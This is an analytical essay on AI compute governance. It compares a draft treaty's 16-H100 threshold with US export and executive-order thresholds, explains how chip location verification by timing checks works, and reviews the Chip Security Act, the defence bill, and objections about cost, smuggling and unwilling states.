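The table converts the treaty's threshold and the two American ones to H100-equivalents. The training times assume 40% utilisation and 16-bit numbers.

| Rule | Threshold | H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10^24 operations | Share of world capacity at sites above this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | More than 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 5 years | Nearly all, but nobody has counted |
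| BIS remote access rule, 2026 | More than 12,000,000 TPP | about 760 | 5 to 6 weeks | Probably over 70% |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | 10^20 operations per second | 50,500 (8-bit) | 14 hours | At least about a third |
| The same order, 16-bit reading | 10^20 operations per second | 101,000 | 7 hours | At least about a fifth |

The treaty's threshold is about 1/47 of BIS's and less than 1/3,000 of the order's. The last column does not show how much capacity each rule covers. For example, BIS's threshold applies only to the computing power that a foreign data centre provides to companies from certain countries, so most sites above 760 H100-equivalents are outside the rule.

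The best evidence on how much capacity is above the order's threshold is Epoch AI's database of data centres, which covered an estimated 46% of the world's deployed AI capacity on 3 December 2026. Its 96 sites have 15.1 gigawatts of power for IT equipment. If each H100 needs about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server and network, a site needs about 50 megawatts to reach the threshold of 50,500 H100-equivalents. At least six sites are far larger, including Google's at Pryor, Oklahoma, with 637,000. Even if the other 90 were all just below the threshold, they would have only 4.5 gigawatts, or 30% of the total. Assuming that capacity is roughly proportional to power, at least 70% of the capacity in the database, or about a third of the world's, is at sites above the threshold.

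The true share must be higher, because the average site in the database has 157 megawatts and some large sites are not in it, but how much higher is unclear. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for its coverage runs from 30 to 79%, so even the minimum share could be anything from a fifth to over half. An older count, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, supports the general picture. When the database launched, 13 large American sites had about 15% of the chips delivered worldwide. They averaged about 190,000 H100-equivalents each.

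No comparable data exist for sites of around 760 H100-equivalents. But the five largest cloud companies owned 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, and they and the neoclouds mostly install chips by the thousand, so the share of capacity above BIS's threshold is probably more than 70%. Some of China's small computing centres may be below the threshold, since a thousand slow chips can have the capacity of only a few hundred H100s.

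There are no data on clusters of about 16 chips. Epoch AI's older dataset, since retired, listed more than 500 GPU clusters and covered 10 to 20% of world cluster performance in March 2025. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* explains that the dataset included only systems with high theoretical performance, which leaves out the laboratories and small companies that the treaty would newly cover. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find most chips quickly because a few large clusters hold most of them. This seems right, but they estimated the number of small clusters by fitting a curve to data on AI supercomputers, so that number is much less reliable.

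Small clusters would also take longest to find. Under the treaty's timetable, inspectors would monitor clusters of over 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, over 1,000 by day 10 and over 100 by day 100. The rest would take up to two years, which conflicts with the draft's 120-day deadline for registering every covered cluster. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, far too little to stand out on a satellite image or in a region's electricity data, so inspectors would have to rely mainly on sales records, informants and owners' declarations.

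### How a chip can show where it is

Sales records show where a chip first went, but not where it is now. To check where chips are, an inspector can visit and count them, or the chips can send a signal. Large-scale smuggling undermines export controls, and *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location verification as a leading proposal for enforcing them.

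In a timing check, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through glass fibre in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the round trip was at most about 400 kilometres, so the chip is no more than about 200 kilometres from the server.

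Suppose a chip is registered in Johor, Malaysia, and the server is across the strait in Singapore. If somebody had moved the chip to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, a reply over fibre would take at least 38 milliseconds. The owner could delay the reply but not speed it up. The check depends on the chip's key staying secret, because another device near the server could use the key to answer in the chip's place.

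The check shows only the maximum distance between a chip and the server it replies to. Cables rarely follow a straight line and network equipment adds delays, so a chip that is where it should be can seem much farther away. A reply fast enough to place a chip within 200 kilometres of Singapore would prove that it was not in China. It would not show which data centre the chip was in, or even which country, since part of Indonesia is also within that distance. Replies to several servers would narrow down the area.

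### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The Senate version, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, would give exporters 180 days to equip advanced chips with location verification. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department if somebody diverted or tampered with a chip, or if it turned up outside its licensed location. Further security measures could follow.

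The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July version of the text, would let companies use regular inspections or inventories at the buyer's site instead of timing checks. A company headquartered in the United States could also certify that it still had all the chips, provided it kept secure control of them. Microsoft, for example, could vouch for its own chips in Malaysia. This option is cheap, but the government would be relying on the owner's word, backed by whatever proof officials demanded.

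The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but it soon announced its own tracking requirement. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that neoclouds outside the United States will have to run Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, so that BIS auditors can confirm which Nvidia chips they have and where. It is now hard to argue that tracking is infeasible for cooperative owners, but Nvidia has declined to discuss whether the tool would defeat a determined smuggler.

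Congress is close to acting. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill, and by July 2026 senators planned to put it in the annual defence bill, according to Senator Banks's office's *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed on 3 December. A senior House Republican released the defence bill's text five days later. It includes new chip-tracking requirements for companies, and the House could vote on it within days, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) confirms that the defence bill uses language from the Chip Security Act.

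The same defence bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official cited by Shepardson and Freifeld. If the bill passes, providers will find it harder to argue that BIS lacked the authority for its November rule.

### The tenant and the workload

The 36,000 B200s planned for ByteDance's use in Malaysia could pass every location check, because they would be where their owner, Aolani, said they were. A check would be more useful with Megaspeed, the Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting chips. It could help show whether the chips had gone to China, but not whether Megaspeed had rented them to Alibaba's subsidiary.

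Location checks also cannot detect when a cluster is put to a new use. If a developer rents its research cluster to a competitor, the chips stay in the same racks and reply to the server as quickly as before. A registry combined with location checks can show that a company still has 10,000 chips at a site, but finding out who is using them and for what requires the provider's records or measurements of the chips' activity.

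Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a registry in which the "custodians" of AI hardware would also report to a national and an international agency how much computation it has performed. In a later stage, the hardware would send these figures directly to the international agency, which could then see when an idle cluster started up even if the owner didn't report it. The agency would still need other information to link the computation to a particular tenant or model.

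### Objections and replies

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could make American chips less secure. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that timing checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. A basic check reveals very little, since the chip only has to sign a number. The security objection is stronger against remote shutdown of chips, which the treaty would allow, because a hacker who took control of that feature could disable whole data centres. Under the July 2025 draft of the Act, owners who distrusted any new feature could choose inspections instead, if the final law keeps that option.

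The treaty would affect universities and small companies more than the Act would, since the Act deals with exported chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues argue that few individuals own so many chips and that moving them to a shared site would not be too burdensome, because researchers already use cloud computing. But the treaty would also restrict the experiments themselves. A laboratory with 24 H100s would pass 10^22 operations after about 12 days at 40% utilisation, so an ordinary two-week experiment would need approval from both inspectors and could use only training methods on an approved list.

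A higher threshold would spare these laboratories, but Scher and colleagues argue that better algorithms would soon make it unsafe. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, the threshold would have to drop from 16 H100s to about five after one year, and to a single H100 after about two and a half, to give the same protection. They therefore also want to restrict research into more efficient training, though they admit that such restrictions are controversial and normally a bad idea. A country that rejects the research restrictions has little reason to adopt the low threshold, which would not work for long without them.

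The cost to industry would be large. Scher and colleagues concede this and the loss of useful AI, but think that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the treaty. Companies could keep running existing models, so their clusters would retain some value, but a developer that had borrowed heavily to train the next generation would lose much of the return it expected. The draft mentions compensation for people who hand over their chips but does not estimate the total. For readers who think the risk is much lower than 10%, or that a treaty would not reduce it much, the cost is the main reason to reject the proposal.

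Companies have already sold millions of chips without location features. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, even if newer chips make up a growing share of the total. They estimate that smugglers have probably taken 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of them could perform 10^24 operations in about seven hours if they all worked on one model. A software update could add location checks to some older chips, but owners could refuse to install it. To encourage them, the treaty would offer the checks together with important security fixes. This might persuade ordinary companies but is unlikely to persuade smugglers, so inspectors would have to find the remaining chips themselves.

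Unwilling governments are harder to deal with. Location checks on Nvidia chips don't cover the chips Huawei makes in China, and a government could protect a secret data centre from inspectors. Under the treaty, members would stop selling chips to countries that refused to join, then use sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on sites where someone was trying to build superintelligence. A country that withdrew would first have to give up or disable its covered clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They rely on the US and China fearing superintelligence enough to jointly pressure everyone else.

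Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in 2025, when neither government was that worried, so they also describe a gradual approach. The US and China would start by tracking the chips in their own countries, making limited declarations about them and researching ways to verify what chips are doing. Limits on training would come later. The American defence bill would be only a partial step, since the Chip Security Act deals with exported chips and would not create a register of chips in the United States, where most of the sites in Epoch AI's database are.
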